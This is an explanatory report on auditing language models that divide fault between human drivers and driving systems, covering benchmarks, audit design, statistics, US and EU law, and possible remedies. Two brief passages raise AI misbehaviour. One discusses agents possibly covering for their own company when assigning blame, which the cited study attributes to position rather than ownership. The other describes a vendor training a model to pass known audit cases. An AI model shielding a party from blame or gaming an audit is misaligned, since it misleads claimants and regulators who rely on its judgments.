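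People also find it difficult to assign roles in cyberbullying. *Network Analysis of Cyberbullying Interactions on Instagram* (2025) describes a set of 35,364 comments that annotators sorted by role. The roles included "aggressive victim", for someone who fought back, and "aggressive defender", for someone who attacked the bully on another person's behalf. The annotators' votes were tied between roles on 40% of the comments. When a tied comment was hostile, the researchers broke the tie in favor of defender, then victim, then bully. A different rule would have labeled some defenders as bullies, so a model's accuracy against these labels would depend partly on the researchers' choice of rule.

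Context should help models judge who is at fault. *Cyberbullying Governance on Social Media* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that researchers increasingly use the whole conversation and who replied to whom, because a single message often doesn't reveal its writer's role. A moderation company that sends a model only the reported comment could therefore create a bias against people who reply to abuse.

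The best recent evidence about misread words comes from *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026), which tested eight systems on 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed. At least five members of the relevant group rated each post, assuming that the writer also belonged to the group. They judged that about 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed way, so always answering "reclaimed" would have been right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better, after the researchers gave them definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use.

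WildGuard, a model built for moderation, flagged every post that used a slur in a reclaimed way as harmful. The comparison is a little unfair, because WildGuard was designed mainly to check people's requests to chatbots, and the researchers had to treat its "harmful" flag as a judgment that the word was derogatory. But the systems that directly answered whether the word was derogatory also agreed poorly with the community. Results were worst for the slur reclaimed by Black communities, on which most systems agreed with the annotators less often than chance would predict.

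Adding a policy statement could improve the score without improving the judgment. When Chance and Chang told Google's ShieldGemma that reclaimed language was not a violation, it became more lenient toward both reclaimed and derogatory posts. The study used older models and tested judgments about the meaning of a word, not about who had attacked whom. A model that fails to distinguish reclaimed from derogatory language could plausibly also treat a target's angry reply as an attack.

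*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin, 2026) tested 12 open models by having them grade replies to hate speech on four qualities, including aggressiveness, and comparing their grades with those of human experts. In some setups, agreement improved substantially when the researchers used the models' scores only to decide which of two replies was better. Similarly, in Yu and colleagues' benchmark on blame, models ranked people fairly well but often chose the wrong level of blame. A moderator who removes every reply above a fixed aggressiveness score needs the scores themselves to be accurate, not only their order.

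### Finding the mistake in a log

In one related task, all the parties are automated. Developers often have several AI agents work on a problem together, with one searching the web, for example, and another writing code. When the team fails, the developer wants to know which agent made the crucial mistake and when. This resembles reading a driving system's log after a crash.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the original benchmark, built from the logs of 127 such systems. It defines a mistake as decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would have made the task succeed. This is close to the but-for test in law. If a log has several decisive mistakes, the earliest one counts as the answer. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours finding these mistakes and were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers.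 The best methods at the time identified the right agent in 53.5% of logs and the right step in 14.2%.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer models do better. The short logs in its test average about 9 steps and the long ones about 29.

| Model | Right agent, short logs | Right step, short logs | Right agent, long logs | Right step, long logs |
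|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 27% | 8% | 61% | 7% |

The percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so Opus 4.8 beat Opus 5 by only one log in the last column. Even so, every model missed the crucial step in most of the long logs.

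Gemma 3 named the agent at fault in 61% of the long logs but found the step where the mistake occurred in only 7%. It may have guessed from the agents' roles or picked an agent that often fails. A model judging a crash could similarly blame the driver because drivers are often at fault, and then write a convincing explanation.

A model can name the wrong step even when its internal states contain information about the right one. Zheng and colleagues trained probes, like those Yu and colleagues used, to pick out the crucial step from the internal states of seven small open models. On short logs, the probe for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters found the right step 48% of the time, while the model itself found it at most 14% of the time with any of three prompting methods. The probe had the advantage of training on logs with known answers. But when the researchers altered the Qwen model's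 processing so that its answer followed the step its internal attention had singled out, the model's accuracy rose to 30%.

The benchmark's definition of a correct answer would not suit a crash under shared control. If the driving system fails to brake and the driver then fails to step in, correcting either failure would prevent the crash, and a court would want to consider both. Under the benchmark's definition, the correct answer would be to blame the system alone because its failure came first, however much time the driver had to react.

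### How a missed error becomes blame for the driver

A model that struggles to find errors in a log could blame people too much without any preference for machines. Suppose that a driver and a driving system each made one mistake and deserve equal shares of the fault. The model finds the driver's mistake with probability d and the system's mistake with probability m, independently of each other. If it finds both mistakes, or neither, it splits the fault evenly. If it finds only one, it assigns all the fault to whoever made it. The driver's average share is then

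50% × (1 + d − m).

The driver's mistake is usually easy to find. The police report records that the driver was looking at a phone, so d might be 0.95. The system's mistake may be one line among thousands in a log, so m might be 0.4. The driver then gets an average of 77.5% of the fault instead of 50%. These numbers are invented, and a real model would rarely assign 100% of the fault to one party, but any model that assigns fault only for the mistakes it finds will tend to blame the driver too much.

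In a matched-pair test, this failure to read the log could look exactly like a bias in favor of machines. If a second human driver replaces the system and admits in a statement to having braked too late, the model will find that mistake almost every time, and the first driver's share will fall to about 50%. The 27.5-point difference arises because the human's mistake is easier to find than the system's. A researcher could check for this by describing the system's mistake in plain words too. If the gap then disappears, the model had been failing to read the log, but if it remains, the model is probably treating the machine differently.

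The error can also favor the driver. Suppose the log ends with a clear message that the braking software failed, while the driver's statement leaves out the phone. With d at 0.4 and m at 0.95, the driver's average share falls to 22.5%, although both parties did the same things as before.

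## How to audit a fault-judging model

A single matched pair of files can mislead, for example when the machine's mistake is hard to find in a log and the human's is easy to spot. An audit needs enough matched pairs to distinguish a real gap in blame from chance, and the auditor must control how the files in each pair differ.

Nobody appears to have published an audit of how language models divide blame between humans and machines, but parts of other studies would be useful in one. Huang and colleagues' study of gender bias in vehicle claims offers a design for matched claims and a way to handle many comparisons. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) tested how well language models trace a fault through a chain of companies, and included control files in which nothing had gone wrong. Nguyen and colleagues wrote yes-or-no questions that check whether a reader has understood what each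 party did. The two measures below, the rules for matching the parties, the test for a negligible gap and the worked numbers are proposals that nobody has yet tried on a fault-judging model.

A claims department or a regulator could run the whole audit through the model's ordinary interface, since it only compares answers.

### Two measures

For separate judgment, the auditor writes each accident twice, once with a human driver and once with a driving system, and submits the two versions in separate chats. The measure is

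separate gap = average of (blame for the human − blame for the machine).

If the model's ratings average 55 out of 100 for the human and 61 for the machine, the separate gap is −6 points.

For joint judgment, a human driver shares the car with a partner. The partner is a driving system in one version and a second human, with their own brake pedal, in the other. The driver does exactly the same thing in both. The measure is

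joint gap = average of (driver's share beside a machine − same driver's share beside a human).

If the model assigns a driver 62% of the fault when the driver is judged alongside a machine and 50% when judged alongside a human, the joint gap is 12 percentage points.

In both measures, a positive number means the model blames the human more than the machine. The two can have opposite signs. People in the driving experiments tended to blame a lone machine more than a lone human, but blamed the human more when both erred in the same car. A model that copied them would have a negative separate gap and a positive joint gap, and an auditor who measured only one would miss the reversal.

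The driver and the machine had different jobs, so comparing the driver's 62% with the machine's share in the same file would be a poor test for bias. The joint gap avoids this problem by comparing the driver only with the same driver.

The auditor should still record everyone's share, because the driver is not the only person who can pick up what the machine's side loses. In this invented example, the company answers for the partner's conduct in both versions:

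| | Driver | Company | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner is a human | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Partner is a machine | 62% | 24% | 14% |
| Difference | +12 | −16 | +4 |

The company loses 16 points of blame. The joint gap includes the 12 that go to the driver but not the 4 that go to the pedestrian, who had nothing to do with the car.

### Building the cases

A base case describes one accident, including its place, time, injury and witnesses. The auditor writes several versions of it that differ only in the features being tested.

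The most important feature is who made the mistake. It could be the driver, the partner or both, and the auditor should write each of these with a human partner and with a machine partner. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Who erred | Driver's share beside a human | Driver's share beside a machine | Joint gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver only | 92% | 93% | 1 |
| Partner only | 4% | 12% | 8 |
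| Both | 50% | 62% | 12 |

The three gaps average 7 points, but that figure describes none of them well. The 8-point gap is probably the most worrying, although it isn't the largest, because it comes from the case where only the partner erred. The driver did nothing wrong there, so giving the driver a larger share of the blame when the partner is a machine is close to a pure case of the moral crumple zone. When both parties erred, someone could justify a larger share by arguing that a driver should watch a machine more closely than a colleague.

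The audit should also include a version of the case in which nobody erred. Arslan paired every file that contained a mistake with a "clean twin" that did not. The model reading the reports never blamed anyone in 7,996 clean files where nobody had raised an alarm. But when one of the AI agents in the chain had raised a false alarm, the model named an innocent party 34.4% of the time with one set of agents and 62.6% with the other. Insurance claims often contain accusations, so some of the clean files should include a statement in which one party wrongly blames the other.

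#### Matching legal standing

A company must legally bear a driving system's share of fault, so replacing the system with a private individual would also replace a company with a person. Nguyen and colleagues cite research by Hans in which jurors held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals. An auditor who ignored this might mistake a model's attitude to companies for an attitude to machines.

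The simplest solution is to put the same company in both versions. The company employs the second driver in one and operates the driving system in the other, and it is described in both files as responsible for what its driver or system did. The answer form lists the driver, the company and the pedestrian in both versions. When the judgments are made separately, the company should likewise be named in both questions or in neither.

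#### Matching control and time

Both versions should give the partner the same view of the road, the same brakes and the same time to react. For example, the file could say that the pedestrian became visible three seconds before impact, and that the car would have stopped if either the driver or the partner had braked within the first second and a half. It should also say what the driver and the partner were each supposed to do. Without these details, the model's judgment may rest on an assumption that a machine reacts faster than a person or that a second human would have shouted a warning.

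Real driving systems differ from people, which may justify some unequal treatment. If a file states that the system and the person have equal abilities, most of that justification is removed, and any remaining gap in blame is harder to defend. However, the result then applies to a somewhat artificial machine. A claims department could add a second set of files with realistic differences, but should keep the two sets separate.

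The auditor can check whether the model has these facts right. Before assigning fault, Nguyen and colleagues' participants answered 9 to 12 yes-or-no questions per case about what each party had done, based on a one-line description, and had to get at least 60% right. A model should answer similar questions in a separate chat, so that they don't influence its verdict. If both files give the same times but the model answers that the human partner could have stopped the car and the machine could not, the gap comes at least partly from misreading the file or assuming something that is not in it.

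People should check the files too. Arslan had one person rate a sample of 40 cases without seeing the answers. The rater identified every mistake correctly but found only 70% of the cases unambiguous, short of the 90% Arslan required. A follow-up showed that the facts were clear in every case, but the rater was unsure whether a missing document mattered. Crash files could easily have this problem, because failing to brake is also an omission. Two people should check each file and answer separately whether it states what happened and whether the failure mattered.

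#### Decided cases

Matched files show whether the model treats the driver differently in the two versions, but not which version it gets wrong. Assigning the driver 62% of the fault may be too harsh, assigning 50% may be too lenient, or both. The audit should therefore include some cases in which a court or arbitrator has already divided the fault.

Auditors have good reasons not to rely too heavily on these cases. One adjuster typically decides a claim, and Huang and colleagues chose matched claims partly because past decisions can contain human bias. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an AI system never appears on a real verdict form, so no verdict gives the correct share of fault for a machine. The law may also affect the splits. Best and Donohue, whom Nguyen and colleagues cite, found that juries were less likely to assign a victim more than 50% of the fault in states where such victims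 recover nothing than in states with no such limit. The comparison doesn't prove that the rule caused this, but an auditor should record which state each case came from and avoid treating a 49% verdict as an exact measurement.

A famous case may also be in the model's training data, so the model could recall the verdict instead of judging the facts. Changing the names and places helps a little, and using unpublished arbitration awards helps more.

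### A bias that vanished

Comparing claims without matching them can go wrong, even when an insurer has thousands of real claims. Arslan's study is a good example.

The study simulated a supply chain with six steps: raw material certification, manufacturing, inspection, freight, distributor intake, and retailer intake. An AI agent handled each step and filed a report. Arslan introduced a mistake at one of the first five steps, and an agent that noticed a problem could say where it thought the problem had started. In some runs, one company owned all six steps. In others, three or six companies divided them.

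One hypothesis was that agents would be reluctant to blame their own company, and the raw results seemed to confirm it:

| Agents | Companies | Right when own company was at fault | Right when another company was at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3 | 13.4% | 44.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6 | 6.1% | 37.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 42.5% | 59.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 | 18.5% | 63.8% |

With six companies involved, GPT-4.1 mini agents were six times as likely to find the source of a mistake when another company was at fault as when their own was. This result does not by itself show that the agents were covering for their employers.

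But each company then owned just one step, so whenever the agent's own company was at fault, the agent was at the step where the mistake had entered. The agent saw a faulty record in its incoming material and understandably attributed it to an earlier step. Ownership and distance from the mistake went together, so the raw comparison couldn't separate their effects.

Arslan could separate the effects of ownership and position by using the runs in which one company owned everything, so no agent had a rival to blame. In those runs, agents one step after the mistake named the right source between 5.4% and 97.7% of the time, depending on where in the chain the mistake occurred. At matched positions, the results with one company and with three were very similar (97.7% and 97.6%, 5.4% and 1.6%, 16.4% and 17.3%), so ownership did not explain the differences.

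In most cars under shared control, the system drives and the human is the last party who could prevent the crash. If an insurer found that its model blamed humans more than machines across its past claims, the cause might be that the model blames whoever acts last. To separate this from a bias against humans, the auditor should write two versions of each joint case, one in which the driver steers while the partner watches and one in which they swap roles, as Awad and colleagues did with their two-driver cars. If the joint gap is 12 points when the driver watches and 0 when the driver steers, the model's harshness toward humans depends on their role, and it applies a stricter standard to a human who supervises a machine than to one who supervises a person.

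An audit should also put each party at fault equally often, because a model that always blames the same party can look accurate if that party is usually at fault. When a document was missing from the chain, GPT-4.1 mini's agents blamed the first step in 88% to 98% of cases, whatever the type of document. Arslan put the mistake at each of the five possible steps equally often, so a model that always named one step would be right only 20% of the time. In a crash audit, the driver and the partner should each be the only one at fault in the same number of cases.

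### Varying the question

An audit that uses one prompt tests only that prompt, which is why Huang and colleagues varied what the file contained. For blame, the auditor could vary

- order, by listing the driver first or last;
- scale, by asking for shares that sum to 100 or for a separate rating of each party;
- language, using the two that the insurer's customers speak most;
- fields, by describing the partner's mistake in plain words or leaving it in the log.

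This makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 formats. The format should stay the same within each matched pair so that it can't cause the gap. The main result should come from the format the insurer uses. Results from the other formats should be reported separately beside it rather than averaged, because a gap of +12 with the driver listed first and −12 with the driver listed last would average to zero.

Auditors also need to report results for shares of a fixed total separately from results for ratings, because a 12-point gap on one scale is not equivalent to a 12-point gap on the other.

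Arslan took agents' reports that contained observations and one clause naming the suspected source, and deleted only that clause. For reports by Claude Haiku 4.5, the reading model's accuracy rose from 8.7% to 35.4% when the agents' suspicion had been wrong, and fell from 80.6% to 71.6% when it had been right. These effects nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy barely changed, from 63.2% to 63.5%. A claims file often contains a similar clause, such as a police officer's opinion about who caused the crash. An auditor who tests the effect of hiding that opinion should report results separately for files where it was right and files where it was wrong.

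The question should not assume that someone is at fault. In one of Arslan's early runs, the prompt said that a mistake had been introduced, which was false for the clean files. The reading model accepted this claim in 62.3% and 83.3% of the clean files where no agent had raised an alarm. With a neutral prompt that allowed for the possibility of no mistake, the figure was zero. "Divide the fault between the driver and the company" also assumes that someone is at fault, so the form needs an option to find nobody at fault.

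Some models will pass the audit only because their answers don't depend on conduct. If a model answers 50/50 every time, both gaps are zero. When Arslan screened seven cheap models for the agents' role, three of them reported no problem in any of 300 attempts, although the chain contained a mistake every time. An auditor can catch this by checking how much the driver's share changes when the mistake is the driver's instead of the partner's. In the table of invented results, it changes by 88 points when the partner is a human and 81 when the partner is a machine. If it changes by only 5 points, the model's answers barely depend on conduct, and a small gap between humans and machines doesn't show that it judges them fairly.

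Missing answers can also create a gap. If a model refused to judge the worst crashes only when a machine was involved, the remaining machine cases would be milder on average. GPT-4o refused to assess up to 5.55% of claims in one version of Huang and colleagues' prompt, but they found no pattern in which claims it refused. The auditor should drop both halves of a pair when either answer is missing, and report how many pairs that removes from each version.

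A full audit is large but manageable. Four possibilities for who erred (driver, partner, both, neither), two kinds of partner and two roles make 16 joint versions of each base case. Separate judgment adds four more versions, in which a human or a machine drives alone, with or without a mistake. With 200 base cases, this makes 4,000 files, and testing each file in all 16 formats requires 64,000 answers. Huang and colleagues collected about twice as many.

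### Count cases, not answers

Suppose that the joint gap averages 12 points over 200 base cases, with a standard deviation of 20 points between cases. The standard error, a measure of how far the average might be off by chance, is

20 / √200 ≈ 1.4 points.

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, from roughly 9 to 15 points, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

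Language models give somewhat different answers when asked the same thing twice, so the auditor may decide to ask five times about each version. That produces 1,000 pairs of answers, and it is tempting to calculate

20 / √1,000 ≈ 0.6 points.

It is wrong to count five answers about one crash as five separate pieces of evidence about crashes in general, because if something in that story makes the model blame the driver more, it will affect all five answers.

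How wrong it is depends on where the variation comes from. A standard deviation of 20 corresponds to a variance of 20² = 400. Suppose that 320 of this comes from real differences between cases and 80 from the model's randomness. Asking five times divides only the 80:

√((320 + 80/5) / 200) ≈ 1.3 points.

The extra 800 pairs of answers reduced the standard error from 1.4 to 1.3, not to 0.6. If the model had no bias at all, an auditor who used 0.6 would report a statistically significant gap about 34% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Writing 1,000 different cases would bring the standard error down to 0.6, so writing new cases is a better use of the auditor's time than repeating questions.

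Cases that resemble each other aren't fully independent either. If an auditor writes 20 accidents and makes ten small variations of each, the sample is closer to 20 independent cases than to 200. Arslan therefore grouped all the answers that came from the same base case. For several results, the study calculated uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a random sample of the 480 base cases, keeps every answer belonging to each case drawn, and records how much the result varies.

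An audit with 200 cases and a standard deviation of 20 has about an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 4 points. It would need about 460 cases to have the same chance of detecting a gap of 2.6 points, which Awad and colleagues found in their nationally representative study.

### Many comparisons

The full design has 128 joint gaps, from four possibilities for who erred, two roles and 16 formats. If each gap has a 5% chance of a false alarm, an unbiased model will produce about six false alarms. An auditor who looks through all 128 gaps and reports the largest will therefore always have a gap to report, even if the model is unbiased.

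The best protection against false positives is to choose one main comparison before seeing any answers. For an insurer, this might be the joint gap when both parties erred and the human was supervising, measured in the format the insurer uses. The other comparisons need a correction for multiple testing.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Huang and colleagues made 24 comparisons for each model and outcome, so their Bonferroni threshold was 0.05/24, or about 0.002. This makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it can miss real differences. Their main method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 1 × 0.05/24, the second with 2 × 0.05/24, and so on. The last p-value below its limit counts as a finding, as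 do all those before it.

The choice of method can change which results count as findings. GPT-4o's seventh-smallest p-value for claim amounts was 0.0094, which is below its limit of 7 × 0.05/24 ≈ 0.0146, so all seven counted. Only four are below the Bonferroni threshold. Huang and colleagues report that their main conclusions hold under both methods, and four findings still show that GPT-4o treated some claimants differently. But the advantage for non-binary claimants after the name was removed (p = 0.0025) is one of the three results that Bonferroni excludes.

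The correction for multiple testing was also applied separately to each combination of model and outcome, which makes 18 sets of 24 tests. Even if no model were biased, about one of the 18 sets would probably still contain a false alarm. The single findings for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could therefore be due to chance, and an insurer using either model should repeat the test before drawing conclusions.

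### Showing that a gap is small

An audit that finds no significant gap does not show that the model is fair, because it may have had too few cases to detect one. Huang and colleagues label three models "broadly fair" because none of their differences were significant. That is a reasonable summary of 1,388 claims, but it would be a poor rule for an audit of 30.

Equivalence testing, a standard method in drug trials, assumes there is a meaningful gap unless the data rule it out. The auditor first decides how large a gap would matter, for example 5 points, and concludes that there is no meaningful gap only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −5 and 5. The interval is 90% because the method uses two one-sided tests at 5% each. With a standard error of 1.4 points, it extends about 2.3 points on each side of the estimate. Applying equivalence testing to a fault-judging model is a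 proposal and is not part of Huang and colleagues' method.

| Base cases | Observed gap | 90% interval | Conclusion with a 5-point limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 12 | 9.7 to 14.3 | Meaningful gap |
| 200 | 4 | 1.7 to 6.3 | There is a gap, but it may or may not matter |
| 200 | 2 | −0.3 to 4.3 | No meaningful gap |
| 30 | 0 | −6.0 to 6.0 | Can't tell |

The model in the last row showed no gap but still can't pass. This is useful in a regulator's test because it gives the insurer a reason to run a larger audit rather than a smaller one.

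The 5-point limit is a judgment about money and fairness, not a statistical result. Five points is $100 on a $2,000 repair, but could be tens of thousands of dollars on a serious injury. The auditor should set the limit before the audit and apply it separately to each scenario for who erred, since gaps of +8 in one and −8 in another would cancel out in an average.

### From points to money

The same 12 points can cost a driver nothing or $50,000, depending on the law. Suppose that the total loss is $100,000. In the first three rows, the driver is the injured party, and in the last two, someone else is suing the driver. The rules are among those that Nguyen and colleagues describe:

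| Rule | Driver at 50% | Driver at 62% | Cost of the 12 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery falls in proportion to fault | Recovers $50,000 | Recovers $38,000 | $12,000 |
| No recovery at 50% or more | Recovers $0 | Recovers $0 | $0 |
| No recovery above 50% | Recovers $50,000 | Recovers $0 | $50,000 |
| Each defendant owes only their own share | Owes $50,000 | Owes $62,000 | $12,000 |
| A defendant above 50% can owe the whole amount | Owes $50,000 | Owes up to $100,000 | Up to $50,000 |

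The auditor should therefore convert each pair of answers into money under the applicable rule and then take the average. Multiplying the average gap by the average claim would miss every case in which a few points carry the driver over a threshold. The auditor should also report how many pairs cross a threshold, because a model with a small average gap could still cost a few people their entire payout.

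These figures assume that the insurer pays according to the model's split. If an adjuster changes the split before payment, the final cost may be smaller. To check this, a claims department should run some of the matched files through its normal process, without telling the adjusters which ones they are, and recalculate the gap from the final decisions.

### Repeating the audit

Huang and colleagues recommend auditing the model again after every update, because its behavior may change unpredictably. A new prompt, a new claims form or a tool that summarizes the input before it reaches the model can have the same effect, so these changes should also trigger an audit.

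A small change between two audits is weak evidence that the model has changed. If each audit has a standard error of 1.4 points and the two are independent, the difference between them has a standard error of about 2.0 points. A fall in the joint gap from 12 to 9 points could therefore be chance. Reusing the same cases usually makes the comparison more precise, but a vendor that has seen the cases could train its model to pass them. A regulator could keep half of the cases secret and compare results on the two halves. If the gap shrinks only on the cases the vendor has seen, the vendor has probably trained the model to pass those cases without reducing its bias on others.

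A company can also change a hosted model in the middle of an audit. Arslan first collected answers with and without the suspicion clause two days apart. Because the model might have changed in between, Arslan repeated the comparison with both kinds of file shuffled together in a single run of 40,278 requests. The new estimates were within 2.3 percentage points of the old ones. Shuffling requires no extra requests, so an auditor should do it from the start instead of running the human and machine versions on different days.

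### What the law requires

The main American and European rules that bear on fault-judging models concern how companies govern AI, whether they tell people about it, and whether it discriminates by characteristics such as race. None of these rules specifically requires a comparison of humans with machines.

The broadest American guidance is a model bulletin on AI that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners adopted in December 2023. MoneyGeek's *How AI Is Changing Insurance in 2026* describes it as a principle-based governance framework and reports that 24 states and Washington, D.C., had adopted it by late 2025. The article also reports that the association planned to pilot a tool for evaluating insurers' AI systems in 10 to 12 states in early 2026. Regulators could add matched blame cases to that tool.

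Colorado has gone further with the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 21-169* (2021), which addresses unfair discrimination in insurance by characteristics such as race and color. The state's Division of Insurance implements it through Regulation 10-1-1, which covers insurers' use of outside consumer data and algorithms that rely on it. The regulation originally applied to life insurers. InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025) explains that an amendment extended it to private car insurers from October 15, 2025, and that they have had to provide evidence of compliance on request since July 1, 2026. The regulation may not cover a model that reads only the statements and the police report, because such a model might not use outside consumer data.

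The regulation also calls for insurers to describe their quantitative testing for unfair discrimination in an annual report, but the Colorado Division of Insurance has been slow to set rules for that testing. Its *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* addressed questions from life insurers, who had a report due in December 2024 and no testing rules to follow. The rules still did not exist when the Division reissued the bulletin on June 10, 2026. Until they do, life, car and health insurers can leave the description out, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*. The regulation's other requirements still apply.

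Colorado's newer law on automated decisions, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027. It covers systems that materially influence important decisions about people, including insurance claims adjudication. It excludes content moderation and does not list arbitration. A company that uses such a system must tell people about it and keep records for at least three years, which may include the system's version and a log of changes. If the outcome is bad for the person, the company has 30 days to explain what role the system played. The person can then ask for a human review, which the company must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must consider the primary evidence and not default to the system's output.

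The 2026 law does not require anyone to test for bias. It also treats insurers subject to the 2021 law as already compliant in their insurance business, so a Colorado car insurer is largely exempt from it. As of June 2026, there were no testing rules for car insurers under the 2021 law.

The attorney general must adopt rules on explanations and human review under the 2026 law by January 1, 2027, but had only an interim draft, dated October 6, when the state held a public hearing on October 26. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The January date still stood as of November 20, according to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*. California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the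 same day, but Zweifel-Keegan does not list insurance among the areas they cover.

Bias between humans and machines could still matter under these laws if it falls more heavily on some people than others. For example, when the other party is a machine, a model might add 12 points to the driver's share of the blame if the driver has one kind of name, but 4 points if the driver has another. The 8-point difference may be evidence of unlawful discrimination. An auditor can test for this by also varying the driver's name or gender, preferably with several names for each group.

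The European Union's AI Act deals more directly with disputes. Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, includes AI that helps judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to the facts, and AI used similarly in alternative dispute resolution. A tool that drafts arbitration awards would probably qualify. An insurer's own estimate of fault, made before any dispute reaches an arbitrator, probably would not. The list's insurance entry covers pricing and risk assessment for life and health policies, not car claims. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are meant to clarify these boundaries.

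Providers of high-risk systems will have to test them and check their training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on July 24, amended the act. The Slovenian regulator AKOS, in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, and the Latvian central bank, Latvijas Banka, give December 2, 2027, as the new start date for the uses listed in Annex III.

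## Ways to correct a blame bias

Every remedy depends on knowing what share of the fault a driver should get, which an audit can't establish even if it finds that a model gives the driver 12 more points of fault when the other party is a machine than when it is a human. No published study appears to have tested a remedy on a gap in blame between humans and machines. The available evidence comes from legal tasks and other biases, so it suggests which remedies might work, but not how much of the gap they would remove.

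### Choosing the target

Suppose people on average give a driver 58% of the fault when the other party is a machine and 50% when it is a human, although the driver does the same thing in both cases. A model that answers 50% both times treats the driver equally. Training it to match people would add an eight-point gap, which is what an insurer that wants equal treatment is trying to remove. An insurer therefore has to decide whether the model should match people or treat the driver equally before changing it.

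Past decisions are attractive training data because insurers have so many of them. In *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026) used millions of past warranty claims to train a model that recommends corrective actions. About 80% of its recommendations nearly matched the recorded ones. A fault-judging model trained this way would also copy any habit adjusters had of blaming drivers. Harrington and Stillwell (2026) trained a model on mock jurors' answers instead. Those answers suit a lawyer who wants to predict a jury, but not an insurer that wants to avoid jurors' mistakes.

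The choice of target can decide whether a model needs correcting at all. In Posner and Saran's experiment on which state's law governed a car accident, GPT-5 always gave the legally expected answer, while judges did so about half the time. GPT-5 therefore needs no correction if the target is the law, but a lot if the target is agreement with judges. Posner and Saran ask of their earlier experiment with GPT-4o whether following the law more closely than judges do makes a model a better or worse judge. They suspect the answer depends less on progress in AI than on old disputes about what judges are for.

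Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, offer a practical way to set a target. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in a person's race or gender, and labeled each pair "invariant" if the answers should be the same, "dependent" if they should differ, and "agnostic" if either was acceptable. An insurer could sort its crash files the same way. If a human partner and a machine partner had the same view, brakes and duties, the driver's share of the blame should probably be the same with either. If the question is who pays for the partner's mistake, the answer should differ. Whether a driver should watch a machine more closely than a colleague is debatable, and the insurer should record its choice instead of leaving it to the model.

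### Questions before percentages

Requiring a model to answer factual questions before it assigns a percentage of fault leaves less room for a general impression of the parties to affect the result. The questions could cover what duty each party had, whether it met that duty, whether meeting it would have made a difference, and whether the party had time to prevent the crash. A reviewer can also check each answer against the file, which is hard to do with a percentage alone.

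Xie, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LexChain*, tested a similar approach on 1,000 Chinese tort judgments. Their prompt led models through the parties, the type of dispute and the relevant statutes, then through conduct, harm, causation and fault, and only then to each defendant's share and the compensation. The liability score, out of 100, covers who was liable, in what proportion, in what form and why:

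| Model | Liability score, plain prompt | Liability score, step-by-step legal prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18.1 | 30.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20.2 | 34.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.3 | 41.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 13.2 | 18.4 |

All eight models in the study improved, but even the best score was low. Part of the gain may come from more complete answers, since the prompt asked for the things GPT-4o was grading. The kind of structure also mattered, because the overall scores of three small models fell when the researchers trained them on generic legal syllogisms (rule, facts, conclusion). The study measured accuracy, not bias, so a model could score higher and still be too hard on drivers.

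It may help to ask a model about the evidence in one chat and for its verdict in another. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), models judging whether evidence supported or refuted a claim often picked a side when the evidence conflicted, even though "conflicting" was an allowed answer. The researchers then had each model list the evidence on both sides in one chat, without mentioning verdicts, and decide in a second chat that included the list. This roughly halved the problem, but the drawbacks differed by model, and one of the four models didn't improve.

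Separate questions can also reveal cases that a percentage hides. *AUDITA* (2026) presents a system for tracing harm caused by groups of AI agents. The system reports duty, breach, causation and harm for each party and, by design, leaves apportionment to courts and insurers. It can report that a party was careless but that the carelessness made no difference, as with a driver who was reading messages but could not have stopped in time anyway.

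This remedy fails if the bias is already in the answers. For example, a model might assume, without support in the file, that the driver could have braked and the machine could not. Even when each answer is correct, models often fail to combine them into a correct decision, as *InsClaimBench* shows. An insurer could combine the answers with a fixed formula instead, but someone would then have to defend the formula.

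### Supplying the rules

A model that works from memory may apply the wrong state's law or an outdated rule. Retrieval-augmented generation addresses this by searching a collection of documents and adding the relevant ones to the prompt. *Traffic Accident Liability Determination* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents TrafficRAG, a system of this kind for Chinese traffic accidents.

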